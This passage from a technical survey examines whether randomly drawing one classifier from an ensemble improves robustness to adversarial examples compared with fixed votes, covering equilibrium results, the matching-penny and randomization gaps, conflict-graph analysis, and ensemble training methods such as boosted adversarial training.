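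The argument requires a positive penalty λ for altering inputs. As λ shrinks towards 0, the condition forces α towards 1, and at λ = 0 no mixture satisfies it. The definition of adversarial risk allows the attacker to alter inputs without penalty, so the proof does not support randomizing against that attacker.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) drops the penalty and lets both players randomize. In its opening example, half of the data are "no" inputs at 0 on a line, and the rest are "yes" inputs, split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker can move each input by at most 1. One classifier says "yes" to the left of −½, and the other says "yes" to the right of ½. Each has an adversarial risk of 1. Choosing between them at random with equal probability lowers the risk to ¾, because the attacker must move each "no" input either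 left or right and so fools only one classifier.

If the attacker always moves the "no" inputs to the right, the operator can cut the risk to ½ by using only the classifier that outputs "yes" on the left. If the attacker instead tosses a coin for each input, the operator gains nothing by changing the probabilities, and the two are in a mixed equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the lowest risk the operator can guarantee by randomizing equals the highest risk the attacker can guarantee before seeing the classifier. An exact equilibrium exists whenever the set of classifiers is finite.

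A mixed equilibrium may put all of the operator's weight on one classifier, so this theorem does not show that randomness is needed. In the example, a fixed rule that always outputs "no" has a risk of ½, which is lower than the draw's. The draw is better than a fixed choice only if the operator is limited to those two classifiers. Meunier and colleagues also ran a simulation with ten randomly generated linear classifiers, on data in which one class lies between two clusters of the other, each 3 units away. The best mixture beat the best single classifier only when the budget was above 2.

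Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, allow every possible decision region. For two classes and an attacker who faces no penalty for moving inputs within a fixed budget, they prove that a pure equilibrium exists, so some deterministic classifier is optimal. This is largely because the attacker can move a "yes" input and a "no" input to the point halfway between them if they lie within twice the budget of each other. A classifier that outputs "yes" there with probability *s* errs on the "no" input with probability *s* and on the "yes" input with probability 1 − *s*. The two errors add up to 1 for every *s*, so randomizing does not reduce their sum.

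If the classes are equally common and the attacker can pair off a share *m* of each class in this way, no rule has a risk below *m*/2. In the example of Meunier and colleagues, every "yes" input lies within a distance of 1 of a "no" input, so *m* is 1 and the lowest possible risk is ½, which the rule that always outputs "no" achieves. Pydi and Jog extend the older formula for equally common classes to classes of unequal size.

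These results are compatible because their assumptions differ. Pinot and colleagues allow a wide range of classifiers but penalize the attacker for each change. Pydi and Jog impose no penalty and allow every decision region. Meunier and colleagues also impose no penalty, but their theorem covers any set of classifiers, however small, and a small set may not contain the deterministic optimum that Pydi and Jog prove to exist. Real operators always work with such a small set, because they have only a handful of trained members. They need to know how much they gain by picking one of those members at random, and whether combining them another way would gain more.

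### The matching-penny gap

Whether drawing a member at random can help depends on two quantities at each input. The first is the total weight of the members that the attacker can fool if it can change the input differently for each one. The second is the largest total weight of members that it can fool with a single change. The *matching-penny gap* is the first quantity minus the second. Both quantities include members that are wrong without any change.

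In the panda example, the five members have equal weight, and two of them, D and E, are already wrong. Suppose that one change also fools C, a different change fools B but leaves C right, and no change fools A. The attacker can fool B, C, D and E individually, and their combined weight is 0.8. A single change can fool members with a combined weight of at most 0.6, so the gap is 0.2.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, for members *h*ᵢ with weights *w*ᵢ,

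$$R_\varepsilon(\text{draw})=\sum_i w_i\,R_\varepsilon(h_i)-\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}].$$

The proof compares two losses at a given input. Against a random draw, the attacker picks the change that fools the members with the largest total weight, and that weight is the draw's loss. The weighted average of the members' own losses is the total weight of all members the attacker can fool with a separate change for each. The gap is the difference between these two losses, and averaging it over the data gives the formula, which holds for any number of classes.

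The gap is never negative, so the draw is never worse than the average of its members. But an operator can always use the best member alone, so the draw is useful only if it beats that member. It does so exactly when the expected gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the lowest risk among them. Adding a weak member raises the average risk, so it is worth including only if it widens the expected gap by more than that increase.

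#### An example in which mixing helps

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four possible inputs in the plane and a budget of 1 in the Euclidean norm. The members *f*₁ and *f*₂ are linear classifiers that are mirror images of each other. The table shows the loss under attack at each input.

| Input | Correct label | Share of data | *f*₁ | *f*₂ | Equal draw | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
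| (0, 1) | yes | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1) | no | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (2.7, 1.1) | no | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (0, −2) | no | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Adversarial risk** | | | **1/3** | **1/3** | **1/4** | |

The improvement comes entirely from the input at (0, −2). The attacker can fool *f*₁ by moving it up and to the right, or *f*₂ by moving it up and to the left. Fooling both at once would take an upward move of about 1.05, just over the budget. The expected gap is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, and the formula gives 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4.

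No linear classifier has a risk below 1/3. If the attacker can fool a classifier at (0, 1), its risk is at least 1/2, so any classifier with a lower risk must be safe there. A linear classifier can be safe at both (0, 1) and two "no" inputs only if (0, 1) is at least 2 away from the line segment joining those two inputs. That distance is 0.1 for the upper two "no" inputs and about 1.97 for either of the other pairs. A linear classifier that is safe at (0, 1) can therefore be safe at no more than one of the three "no" inputs. Each of the others adds 1/6 to its risk, which is then at least 1/3.

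They also give a more extreme example, in which the data consist of one input and each linear member has a boundary that just touches the edge of the region the attacker can reach. Each member can be fooled by exactly one change to the input, and that change is different for each member. Every member alone has a risk of 1, but choosing uniformly at random among infinitely many of them has a risk of 0.

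#### An example in which mixing gains nothing

Suppose every member labels numbers within some distance *r* of 0 as "yes", and only *r* differs between members. If a "no" input is at 1.4 and the attacker has a budget of 0.5, the attacker can make the member with *r* = 1 misclassify the input by moving it to 0.9. The member with *r* = 2 also outputs "yes" at 0.9, so the same change works on both.

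These members have parallel boundaries, and each "yes" region contains all the smaller ones. On a "no" input, any change that fools the member with the smallest region also fools every other member. On a "yes" input, any change that fools the member with the largest region among those the attacker can fool also fools the rest of those members. So the gap is zero on every input, the draw's risk equals the members' average risk, and the best member alone does at least as well as the draw.

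The same holds for nested "yes" regions of any shape. For example, the regions are nested when copies of a spam filter differ only in the score above which they block a message. Picking the cut-off at random for each message therefore cannot lower the filter's adversarial risk below that of the best single cut-off.

### Some fixed vote is at least as robust as the draw

Nested regions are also central to proving the converse result of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, that with two classes, some fixed vote of the same members is at least as robust as the draw. Let *p*(*x*) now be the weight of the members that output "yes" at *x*, whether or not "yes" is correct. For a threshold *t* between 0 and 1, let *V*ₜ be the fixed vote that outputs "yes" when *p*(*x*) is above *t*. The proof has four steps.

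1. Pick *t* at random, evenly between 0 and 1, and answer with *V*ₜ. The answer is "yes" when *t* falls below *p*(*x*), which has probability *p*(*x*). A random threshold therefore gives every input the same label probabilities as a random member, and so the same adversarial risk.
2. The votes *V*ₜ have nested regions, because an input that passes a high threshold also passes every lower one.
3. Nested regions have no matching-penny gap. By the gap formula, the risk of picking a threshold at random is exactly the average of the risks of the votes *V*ₜ.
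4. An average cannot be lower than all the numbers that go into it. At least one *V*ₜ therefore has a risk no higher than the draw's.

The first two steps of the argument depend on there being only two classes, because they use a single number to describe how the members split and a single threshold to turn that number into a label. The argument can fail with three or more classes.

With *M* equally weighted members, there are only *M* different votes, from requiring at least one yes to requiring all *M*. The draw's risk is the plain average of these votes' risks. With unequal weights, the number of different votes can grow as fast as 2ᴹ, and the average weights each vote by the length of the range of thresholds that produce it.

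For two members, the candidate rules are "either says yes" and "both say yes". On the four inputs above, the two rules are safe at (0, 1), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ output "yes" after every allowed change. "Either says yes" fails at all three "no" inputs, because the attacker needs only one member to output "yes", so its risk is 1/2. "Both say yes" is safe at those three inputs, because the attacker can never make both members output "yes" at once, so its risk is 0. The average of these risks is 1/4, which is the risk of the draw.

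The draw is better than any linear classifier, but a fixed combination of the same two linear classifiers is perfect. The combination outputs "yes" only when both classifiers do, so its "yes" region is a wedge, which no single straight boundary can produce. This result is consistent with that of Pydi and Jog. Every "yes" input is more than 2 away from every "no" input, so an attacker with a budget of 1 cannot move one of each to the same point. The lowest possible risk over all decision regions is therefore 0, and the fixed combination achieves it.

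Suppose that for any two classifiers in the allowed set, the set also contains the classifier that outputs yes when either does and the one that outputs yes when both do. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that a random draw from finitely many classifiers in such a set can't beat the best single one. The set of all decision regions has this property, but the set of linear classifiers does not. Their threshold theorem also covers random noise added to the input. The fixed counterpart is then a vote over noisy copies of the input, with a suitable threshold.

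#### The right threshold may not be one half

The theorem does not guarantee that a plain majority vote is at least as robust as the draw. Suppose a third member that always outputs "yes" joins *f*₁ and *f*₂. A majority then needs only one more "yes", so the vote is equivalent to the "either says yes" rule and has a risk of 1/2. At each "no" input, the attacker can make exactly two of the three members wrong, so the draw's risk is only 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Requiring all three members to output "yes" still gives a risk of 0.

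The factor-of-two bound for ordinary inputs also holds for altered ones, so under attack the plain majority vote's risk is at most twice that of a classifier drawn at random from the ensemble.

The best threshold depends on the data as well as the members. The "both say yes" rule protects "no" inputs but leaves "yes" inputs more exposed, because an attacker only has to fool one member to get a "yes" input rejected. It works well in the example because both members are safe at the only "yes" input. An operator who expects attacks mainly on one class, such as spam disguised as legitimate mail, has a reason to shift the threshold to protect that class.

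The theorem also leaves out computation. The vote runs every member on each query, while the draw runs only one. If running the whole ensemble takes too much computation, a draw can still be the sensible choice with two classes, but only for that reason.

### How good or bad a draw can be

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work out what the members' own risks imply for the draw, with any number of classes. For two members with risks η₁ and η₂, let *P* be the share of inputs at which the attacker can fool either member but not both with one change. If *P* is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂, the best draw gives the members equal weights, and its risk is

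$$\tfrac12\,(\eta_1+\eta_2-P).$$

Otherwise, the operator should use the better member alone. In the linear example, *P* is 1/6 and the members have the same risk, so equal weights are best and the formula gives 1/4 again.

A slightly better member should not get slightly more weight. If the weights are *w* and 1 − *w*, the loss at a matching-pennies input is the larger of the two, which is lowest when *w* is one half. At every other input, the loss is constant or linear in *w*. The total loss therefore consists of two straight pieces that meet at one half, and it is lowest either there or at one of the ends, where one member gets all the weight. With three members, ten sets of weights are enough to find the best draw: each member alone, each pair equally, all three equally, and the three ways of giving one member a half and the others a quarter each.

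For *M* members sorted from the lowest risk η₁ to the highest η_M, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that

$$\min_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{k}\;\le\;R_\varepsilon(\text{draw})\;\le\;\eta_M.$$

If the risks are 0.50, 0.56 and 0.90, the three ratios are 0.50, 0.28 and 0.30, so no draw can have a risk below 0.28. This lower limit describes the ideal case in which every change fools only one member. With two members, the draw therefore cannot beat the better one if the other's risk is more than twice as high.

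This kind of reasoning can expose a faulty test. Pinot and colleagues built a mixture for CIFAR-10 that gave 80% of the weight to an adversarially trained network and 20% to a second network. They measured a robust accuracy of 42% for adversarial training alone and 55% for the mixture. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, an attacker can fool the second network on every input. The mixture's loss is then at least 0.8 on the 58% of inputs where the attacker can fool the adversarially trained network, and at least 0.2 on the rest. Its risk is therefore at least about 0.55 and its robust accuracy at most about 45%, so the attack behind the 55% figure must have missed many errors.

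#### Averaged scores can be worse than every member

The upper limit in the formula means a draw is never less robust than its worst member. The gap formula also implies this, because the draw's risk is at most the members' average risk. Fixed rules don't have this guarantee, and Dbouk and Shanbhag construct a case in which averaging the members' scores is less robust than using any one of them.

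One linear member scores an input (*x*₁, *x*₂) as *x*₁ + *x*₂, and another scores it as *x*₁ − *x*₂. Each predicts "yes" if its score is at least 0. The data consist of two equally common inputs, (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the correct answer for both is "yes". At (−1, 2), the scores are 1 and −3, so only the first member is right. At (−1, −2), the scores are −3 and 1, so only the second is right. An attacker with a budget below about 0.7 in the Euclidean norm cannot change either correct answer. Each member therefore has an adversarial risk of 1/2, and so does any random choice between them.

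The average of the two scores is *x*₁, which is −1 at both inputs. The averaged ensemble therefore outputs "no" every time and has a risk of 1, even without an attack. The confident wrong score outweighs the other one, as it did on the panda image.

Averaging the scores causes the failure, because a rule that outputs yes when either member does is right on both inputs and has a risk of 0. Counting labels with the wrong threshold does as badly as averaging, since a rule that requires both members to output yes is always wrong here. Dbouk and Shanbhag caution that their example does not show that deterministic ensembles are more vulnerable in general. It does mean that an operator who cannot test the combined rule properly takes a smaller risk by picking a member at random, provided all the members are reasonably robust.

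### Measuring the gap on a real ensemble

Dbouk and Shanbhag report enough figures to estimate the gap for equally weighted ensembles of five small networks on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255 in the max norm. The gap formula still applies even though CIFAR-10 has ten classes. For the first ensemble, they trained the networks independently against attack. The networks' average robust accuracy was 42.1% and the draw's was 45.8%, so the expected gap was about 3.7 percentage points. For the second, they trained each new network on images altered to fool the current draw. The average was lower, at 39.8%, but the draw's accuracy was 47.4%, so the expected gap was about 7.5 points.

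Both gaps are small compared with the largest gaps possible given the members' risks. For the second ensemble, the lower limit on the draw's risk is about 13%, but the measured risk was about 53%. Most changes that fool one of these networks also fool several others.

The estimates depend heavily on the attack. For the independently trained networks, the draw's accuracy was 49.3% under an attack that follows the gradient of the average loss, compared with 45.8% under the stronger attack. The weaker attack gives an estimated gap of 7.2 points, about twice the figure from the stronger one. An attack that misses changes that fool several members at once makes randomness look better than it is.

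The following procedure measures the gap and, with two classes, compares the draw with every fixed vote.

1. Fix the norm, the budget and the members' weights, and set aside labelled inputs that played no part in training. Split them into two halves.
2. Attack each member separately on every input. Record which members the attack fools, including those that are wrong without any change. The weighted share of successes, averaged over the inputs, is the members' average risk.
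3. Run every member on every altered input from step 2. Some changes made for one member will fool others, and this check costs little.
4. Search for single changes that fool as much weight as possible, using an attack designed for a random draw, such as the one that Dbouk and Shanbhag use, which works through the members in random order and pushes the input towards each one's boundary. Restart it from several points, and keep the largest weight found at each input in steps 3 and 4.
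5. Update the record from step 2 with any member that only the joint search managed to fool. Then subtract the largest weight from the total weight of members fooled at each input, and average the result to get the expected gap.
6. Compare the gap with the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. If the gap is not clearly larger, use the best member or a fixed vote. With two equal members and matching pennies at 10% of 10,000 inputs, the gap is 5 points with a standard error of only 0.15, so a weak attack is a much bigger worry than sampling error.
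7. Try other weights. Two members need only one comparison and three need ten. For larger ensembles, Dbouk and Shanbhag give an algorithm that repeatedly attacks the draw and shifts weight away from the members that the attack fools most often.
8. With two classes and *M* equal weights, let *N* be the largest number of members that one change fools at an input. The vote "at least *j* say yes" fails on a "no" input if *N* is at least *j*, and on a "yes" input if *N* is at least *M* − *j* + 1. The values of *N* therefore give the risk of the draw and of all *M* votes without any further attacks. Choose *j* on one half of the inputs and measure its risk on the other.

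If the search in step 4 misses a change, it can understate the risk of both the draw and the votes. The threshold theorem still holds for the recorded values of *N*, because the draw's measured risk is exactly the average of the measured risks of the *M* votes. The best vote will therefore always match or beat the draw on the half used to choose *j*. If the draw does better on that half, that points to a mistake in the calculation, but on the other half it may do better by chance.

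## Deciding whether randomness can help with three or more classes

With two classes, some fixed vote is always at least as robust as a random draw from the same members. With three or more classes, a randomized classifier can have a lower adversarial risk than every deterministic classifier, including ones that nobody could train. The *randomization gap* is the size of this advantage:

$$\text{randomization gap}=\min_{h}R_\varepsilon(h)-\min_{H}R_\varepsilon(H).$$

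Here *h* ranges over all deterministic classifiers and *H* over all randomized ones. The randomization gap depends only on the data and the attacker's budget, whereas the matching-penny gap is specific to a particular ensemble. The randomization gap is never negative, because a deterministic classifier is a randomized one that always makes the same choice.

### Three inputs that no fixed rule handles well

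The first counterexample comes from *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022). Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) found it independently in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*.

Suppose the data consist of three equally likely inputs, labelled "cat", "dog" and "fox", at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1.9. The attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. This is enough to move any two inputs to the same point, because the midpoint between them is 0.95 from each, but not all three, because even the centre of the triangle is about 1.10 from each corner.

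A classifier protects an input if it labels that input correctly after every allowed change. A deterministic classifier must pick one label for the point where the cat and the dog can meet. If it picks "cat", the attacker moves the dog there, so it cannot protect both inputs. The same is true of the other two pairs. A deterministic classifier can therefore protect at most one of the three inputs, for example by always answering "cat", and its risk is at least 2/3.

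Where the attacker can move two inputs to the same point, a randomized classifier can pick each of their labels with probability 1/2. Each input then gets its correct label at least half the time, wherever the attacker moves it. The risk is 1/2, and the randomization gap is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

A random draw from two members is enough to achieve this:

| Inputs that can reach the point | Member 1 | Member 2 |
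|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | cat | dog |
| dog and fox | dog | fox |
| fox and cat | fox | cat |

At points that the attacker can reach from only one input, both members return that input's label. The attacker can fool either member on every input, so each has a risk of 1 by itself. But no single change to an input fools both, so choosing between them with equal probability has a risk of 1/2, which is lower than the risk of any deterministic classifier.

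With two classes, always answering with the more common class protects at least half of the data, so a random classifier that protects every input half the time does no better on average. But the most common of three classes may make up only a third of the data, and then the random classifier can do better. García Trillos and colleagues show that this advantage disappears if one of the three inputs has at least half of the probability, or if an attack can move all three to the same point. In both cases, always giving the most common label is optimal.

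### Conflict graphs and set packing

In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) show how to calculate the gap for any finite set of labelled inputs, using a method that Dai and colleagues introduced. Each input has a perturbation ball, which contains every point the attacker can move it to. In the *conflict graph*, each input is a node, and an edge joins two inputs with different labels and overlapping balls. Two balls overlap exactly when their inputs are at most 2ε apart.

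The *conflict hypergraph* also includes groups of more than two inputs. A hyperedge is a set of inputs, all with different labels, whose balls share at least one point. Each single input also counts as a hyperedge. In the triangle, each pair of inputs forms a hyperedge, but all three together do not.

Let *w*ᵢ be the probability of input *i*, and let *q*ᵢ be the lowest probability with which the classifier labels it correctly anywhere in its ball. The accuracy under attack is the sum of *w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ. If several inputs form a hyperedge, the attacker can move any of them to a shared point. The classifier's label probabilities at that point add up to 1, and the inputs all have different labels, so their values of *q*ᵢ add up to at most 1. The best possible accuracy is therefore the solution to

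$$\max_q\;\sum_i w_i q_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in e}q_i\le 1\ \text{ for every hyperedge } e.$$

For a deterministic classifier, each *q*ᵢ must be 0 or 1. For a randomized one, it can be anything from 0 to 1.

Any values that satisfy these constraints also correspond to a classifier. At each point, this classifier gives each class a probability equal to the largest *q*ᵢ among the inputs of that class whose balls contain the point. The inputs with these largest values form a hyperedge, so the probabilities add up to at most 1, and any class can take the remainder. If every *q*ᵢ is 0 or 1, the classifier is deterministic.

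The deterministic problem is *set packing*, which means choosing a set of inputs with the largest total weight such that no two share a hyperedge. The randomized problem is *fractional set packing*, which also allows choosing a fraction of an input. The randomization gap is the difference between the two maximum weights. With two classes, every edge joins a "yes" input to a "no" input, and allowing fractions never increases the maximum weight in such graphs, by a standard theorem.

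### A ring of five inputs

In another example, five equally likely inputs of different classes are at the corners of a regular pentagon with sides of 1.9, and the budget is again 1. Each input's ball overlaps only those of its two neighbours, because the other inputs are about 3.07 away. The conflict graph is therefore a ring.

A classifier that fully protects one input cannot protect either of its neighbours. A deterministic classifier can therefore protect at most two of the five inputs, so its risk is at least 3/5.

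A randomized classifier can protect every input half the time, because setting every *q*ᵢ to 1/2 satisfies the constraint on each edge. It cannot do better on average. Adding the constraints for all five edges counts each *q*ᵢ twice, so twice their sum is at most 5 and their average is at most 1/2. The lowest randomized risk is therefore 1/2, and the gap is 3/5 − 1/2 = 1/10.

The example needs only three classes, because only neighbours in the ring need different labels. The five labels could be cat, dog, cat, dog, fox. Two classes would have to alternate, which is impossible in a ring with an odd number of inputs. In a ring with an even number, a deterministic classifier can protect every second input and match the coin toss. For an odd ring of *n* equally likely inputs, the gap between the deterministic classifier and the coin toss is 1/(2*n*), which shrinks as the ring grows.

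### A gap of almost one half

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues extend the triangle to *K* classes. Each class has one input, the basis vector with a 1 in that class's coordinate and 0s elsewhere. The *K* inputs are equally likely, and any two are √2 apart. With a Euclidean budget of 1/√2 (about 0.707), an attacker can move any two inputs to their midpoint, but cannot move any three to a common point.

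Since every pair of inputs is in conflict, a deterministic classifier can protect only one input, and its risk is at least 1 − 1/*K*. A randomized classifier can protect every input half the time, which gives a risk of 1/2. The gap between the two risks is 1/2 − 1/*K*, which is 0.4 for ten classes and 0.49 for a hundred.

The result depends heavily on the budget. In general, *m* of these inputs can meet at one point if the budget is at least √((*m* − 1)/*m*). If *m* can meet but *m* + 1 cannot, the best randomized classifier protects each input with probability 1/*m*. For ten classes, this gives:

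| Euclidean budget | Inputs that can meet | Lowest deterministic risk | Lowest randomized risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.707 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.707 to 0.816 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.816 to 0.866 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 0.866 to 0.894 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.949 or more | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Randomness helps most when the attacker can confuse any two classes but not several at once.

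The gap is at most one half on any data set. By the factor-of-two bound, if the best randomized classifier has risk *R*, the fixed rule that always returns its most likely label has risk at most 2*R*, so the gap is at most *R*. The gap is also at most 1 − *R*, because no risk exceeds 1. These two limits add up to 1, so the smaller one is at most 1/2.

The basis vectors are an artificial case, with only one input per class. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also construct data with many inputs per class and a gap as close to one half as desired. They start from a conflict graph such as the ring of five and repeatedly replace it with six linked copies of itself. Each step multiplies the number of inputs by six, but multiplies the number that a deterministic classifier can protect by at most four. After four steps from the ring of five, there are 6,480 inputs, and a deterministic classifier can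 protect at most 512 of them. A randomized classifier can protect every input half the time, so the gap is at least 0.42.

### Which data can have a gap

For a given set of inputs, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that some choice of probabilities produces a positive gap exactly when the conflicts contain at least one of three structures:

- A clique that is not a hyperedge. This is a group of inputs in which any two can meet at some point, but the whole group cannot meet at one point. The triangle and the basis vectors are examples.
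- An odd hole. This is a ring of five or more inputs, odd in number, in which each input conflicts with its two neighbours and with no other input in the ring.
- An odd anti-hole. This is the reverse of an odd hole: each input conflicts with every other input in the ring except its two neighbours.

If none of these structures is present, the gap is zero for any probabilities. For example, suppose three of four equally likely inputs can all meet at one point, and the fourth conflicts with only one of them. The lowest risk is then 1/2 with or without randomness.

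A structure does not guarantee a gap for the actual probabilities. For example, the triangle has no gap if one class makes up more than half of the data. Checking for the structures can therefore rule out a benefit from randomness but cannot establish one.

#### The maximum norm

In the max norm, perturbation balls are boxes, and two boxes overlap when their ranges overlap in every coordinate. If every pair in a set of ranges on a line overlaps, all the ranges share a point. Choosing such a point for each coordinate gives a point in all the boxes. Every clique is therefore a hyperedge, which rules out gaps like the triangle's.

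The basis vectors show the difference. In the max norm, any two of them are 1 apart, so they begin to conflict at a budget of 1/2. But at that budget, all *K* can already be moved to the point whose coordinates are all 1/2, so the gap is zero.

Odd holes and odd anti-holes can still occur under the max norm. The construction with six linked copies also works under this norm, so the gap can still come close to one half.

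#### Why the gap is hard to compute

Once the hyperedges are known, linear programming can find the randomized optimum efficiently. The deterministic optimum is harder to compute because it requires solving a set packing problem, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every such problem in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that deciding whether the gap is at least a given size is co-NP-complete. One can refute a claim that the gap is large by presenting a sufficiently good set of inputs that a deterministic classifier can protect. Confirming the claim requires showing that no such set exists, and there is no known short proof that works in every case. They conjecture that no efficient test can identify exactly which data have a positive gap.

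### From ideal classifiers to trained networks

All these results assume that the list of inputs is finite and that a classifier can assign any label to any point. Such a classifier can memorize the list, while a trained network has to label new inputs and can learn only some decision regions.

A positive randomization gap therefore does not show that a random draw from trained networks will beat a fixed vote of the same networks, and a random draw may still beat the best single trained network when the gap is zero. An operator has to measure the ensemble's matching-penny gap. With three or more classes, they also have to attack each candidate vote directly to estimate its risk, because the two-class shortcut for computing that risk doesn't apply.

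### What is known about real images

Dai and colleagues calculated limits on the optimal risk for image data sets under attacks bounded in Euclidean distance. The full linear program was too large to solve for ten-class problems, so they calculated a lower limit on the randomized risk and an upper limit on the deterministic risk. For the lower limit, they kept only the constraints on small groups of inputs. For the upper limit, they considered putting the inputs in a random order and protecting each one that comes before every input it conflicts with.

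The randomization gap is at most the difference between these limits. On the full training sets of CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), the limits nearly coincide at small budgets, so Dai and colleagues expect little difference between deterministic and randomized classifiers there. The upper limit rises sharply from a budget of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Above those budgets, the limits give little indication of whether the gap is large or small.

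Two images conflict only if they are within twice the budget of each other. In CIFAR-10, an image's nearest neighbour from another class is on average 8 to 11 away in Euclidean distance, depending on the class, while the usual budgets are 1 or less. At budgets of 1 and 2, the optimal risk on the training set is 0, so a random classifier cannot do better there than the best fixed one.

For three MNIST digits (1, 4 and 7), they solved the whole linear program. Since the gap is never larger than the lowest randomized risk, these results also limit the gap:

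| Euclidean budget | Lowest randomized risk, and so the largest possible gap |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.0045 |
| 2.5 | 0.026 |
| 3.0 | 0.110 |
| 3.5 | 0.259 |

These figures are for the training images and would probably be higher for a larger set, because more images create more conflicts. With only 1,000 images per digit, the risk at a budget of 3.0 was 0.088 instead of 0.110.

Conflicts among three or more images had surprisingly little effect. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, including about 3 million hyperedges of three images and 10 million of four did not change the lower limit. In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) found much the same with 100 images per class from MNIST and CIFAR-10, in both the Euclidean and max norms. Limits based on pairs and on triples were almost identical when the risk was below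 0.3.

Randomness might matter more at large budgets, where the linear program of Dai and colleagues gives many images a *q* close to 1/2, as in the triangle and the ring. Dai and colleagues also tested three artificial clusters of points arranged in a triangle. Above a budget of roughly 2.5, the randomized optimum was better than both deterministic rules they tried, though another deterministic rule might have done better.

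No published work up to 2026 appears to have measured the randomization gap on natural data. The 2025 paper by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues contains no experiments. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the lower limits to cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers minimize in training, but these limits are for classifiers that output probabilities. Measuring the gap also requires the lowest risk that a deterministic classifier can achieve.

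At the usual budgets, imperfect training reduces accuracy far more than the lack of randomness could. Dai and colleagues adversarially trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships). Its loss did not fall much below 0.6 at a budget where the optimal loss was close to 0. The randomization gap between the best deterministic and best randomized classifiers must also be close to 0 at that budget, so imperfect training accounts for nearly all of the shortfall.

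## Building a randomized ensemble or a vote over noisy copies

Some operators train several networks and draw one at random for each query, which takes no more computation per query than a single network. Others classify many noisy copies of the input and return the most common label, which is slow but comes with a mathematical guarantee.

### Training members for a random draw

The risk of a draw is its members' average risk minus the expected matching-penny gap. A training method therefore has to keep each member robust and make the members fail on different changes to the same input. Either goal is easy to meet alone. Identical copies of a robust network are all robust, but any change that fools one fools them all, so the gap is zero. An undefended network often fails on different changes than a robust one does, but an attacker can fool it on every input.

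#### Boosted adversarial training

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, build a mixture of two networks in four steps:

1. Train the first network by adversarial training, with PGD attacks of up to 0.031 in the max norm.
2. Attack the finished network to make an altered copy of each training image.
3. Train the second network on the altered images in the ordinary way, without any new attacks.
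4. Answer each query with the second network with probability α and with the first otherwise. Try several values of α and keep the best. The published results use 0.2.

They illustrate the idea with a drawing of two classes of points. An attacker can push eight points across the boundary of the best ordinary classifier. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which prevents five of these attacks but allows four new ones, leaving seven. If the defender instead tosses a coin to choose between the original classifier and its best reply, two of the eight attacks still always work, the other six work half the time, and so do three new ones. The expected number of successes is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

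To add more members, Pinot and colleagues train each new network on images altered to fool the current mixture.

Step 3 is the weak point because the second network never trains against attacks on itself, so an attacker can fool it on every input. Dbouk and Shanbhag's result for two members also means that a weight of 0.2 can never be better than both 0 and 0.5. If a search over α selects 0.2, the attack used in the search is probably too weak. Stronger attacks did later break this defence.

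#### Training the members together

Meunier and colleagues start with the weights. For a fixed set of networks, the draw's adversarial risk is a convex function of the weights, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Their algorithm starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. For each training input, find the change that does the most damage to the current mixture.
2. Measure each network's average loss on the altered inputs.
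3. Lower each network's weight in proportion to its loss, then move to the nearest set of weights that are non-negative and add up to 1.

If losses lie between 0 and 1, the best weights found in *T* rounds with *L* networks have a risk within

$$2\delta+\frac{2\sqrt L}{\sqrt T}$$

of the lowest possible on the training set. Here δ limits the error in the measured losses that comes from using an imperfect attack. With four networks, the second term falls to 0.01 only after 160,000 rounds. The first term is a bigger problem, because finding the worst change exactly is usually NP-hard, so nobody knows how large δ is for a real network.

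A second version replaces the worst change with a smooth average over random changes that counts the damaging ones more heavily. This makes the search for weights faster. On two-dimensional data with ten linear classifiers, its results approached those of the first version as the smoothing parameter shrank. But the bound on its sampling error contains a factor of *e* raised to one over that parameter, or about 22,000 when the parameter is 0.1. Random changes to an image also rarely include the few that fool a network.

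Meunier and colleagues alternate between training the networks and updating the mixture's weights. For most batches of images, they attack the current mixture, pick one network at random and update it on the altered images. Occasionally, they hold the networks fixed and update the weights. With a single network, this is ordinary adversarial training.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with up to four ResNet-18 networks (a common mid-sized design), using attacks that changed images by up to 8/255 in the max norm. Robust accuracy was a little over 1 point higher than for one adversarially trained network, with no loss on unaltered images. Training took about four times as long for two networks, eight times for three and twelve times for four. They ran each setting only twice and kept the better run, so a difference of 1 point is weak evidence. They also say that the amount of computation required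 makes it difficult to draw precise conclusions.

#### BARRE

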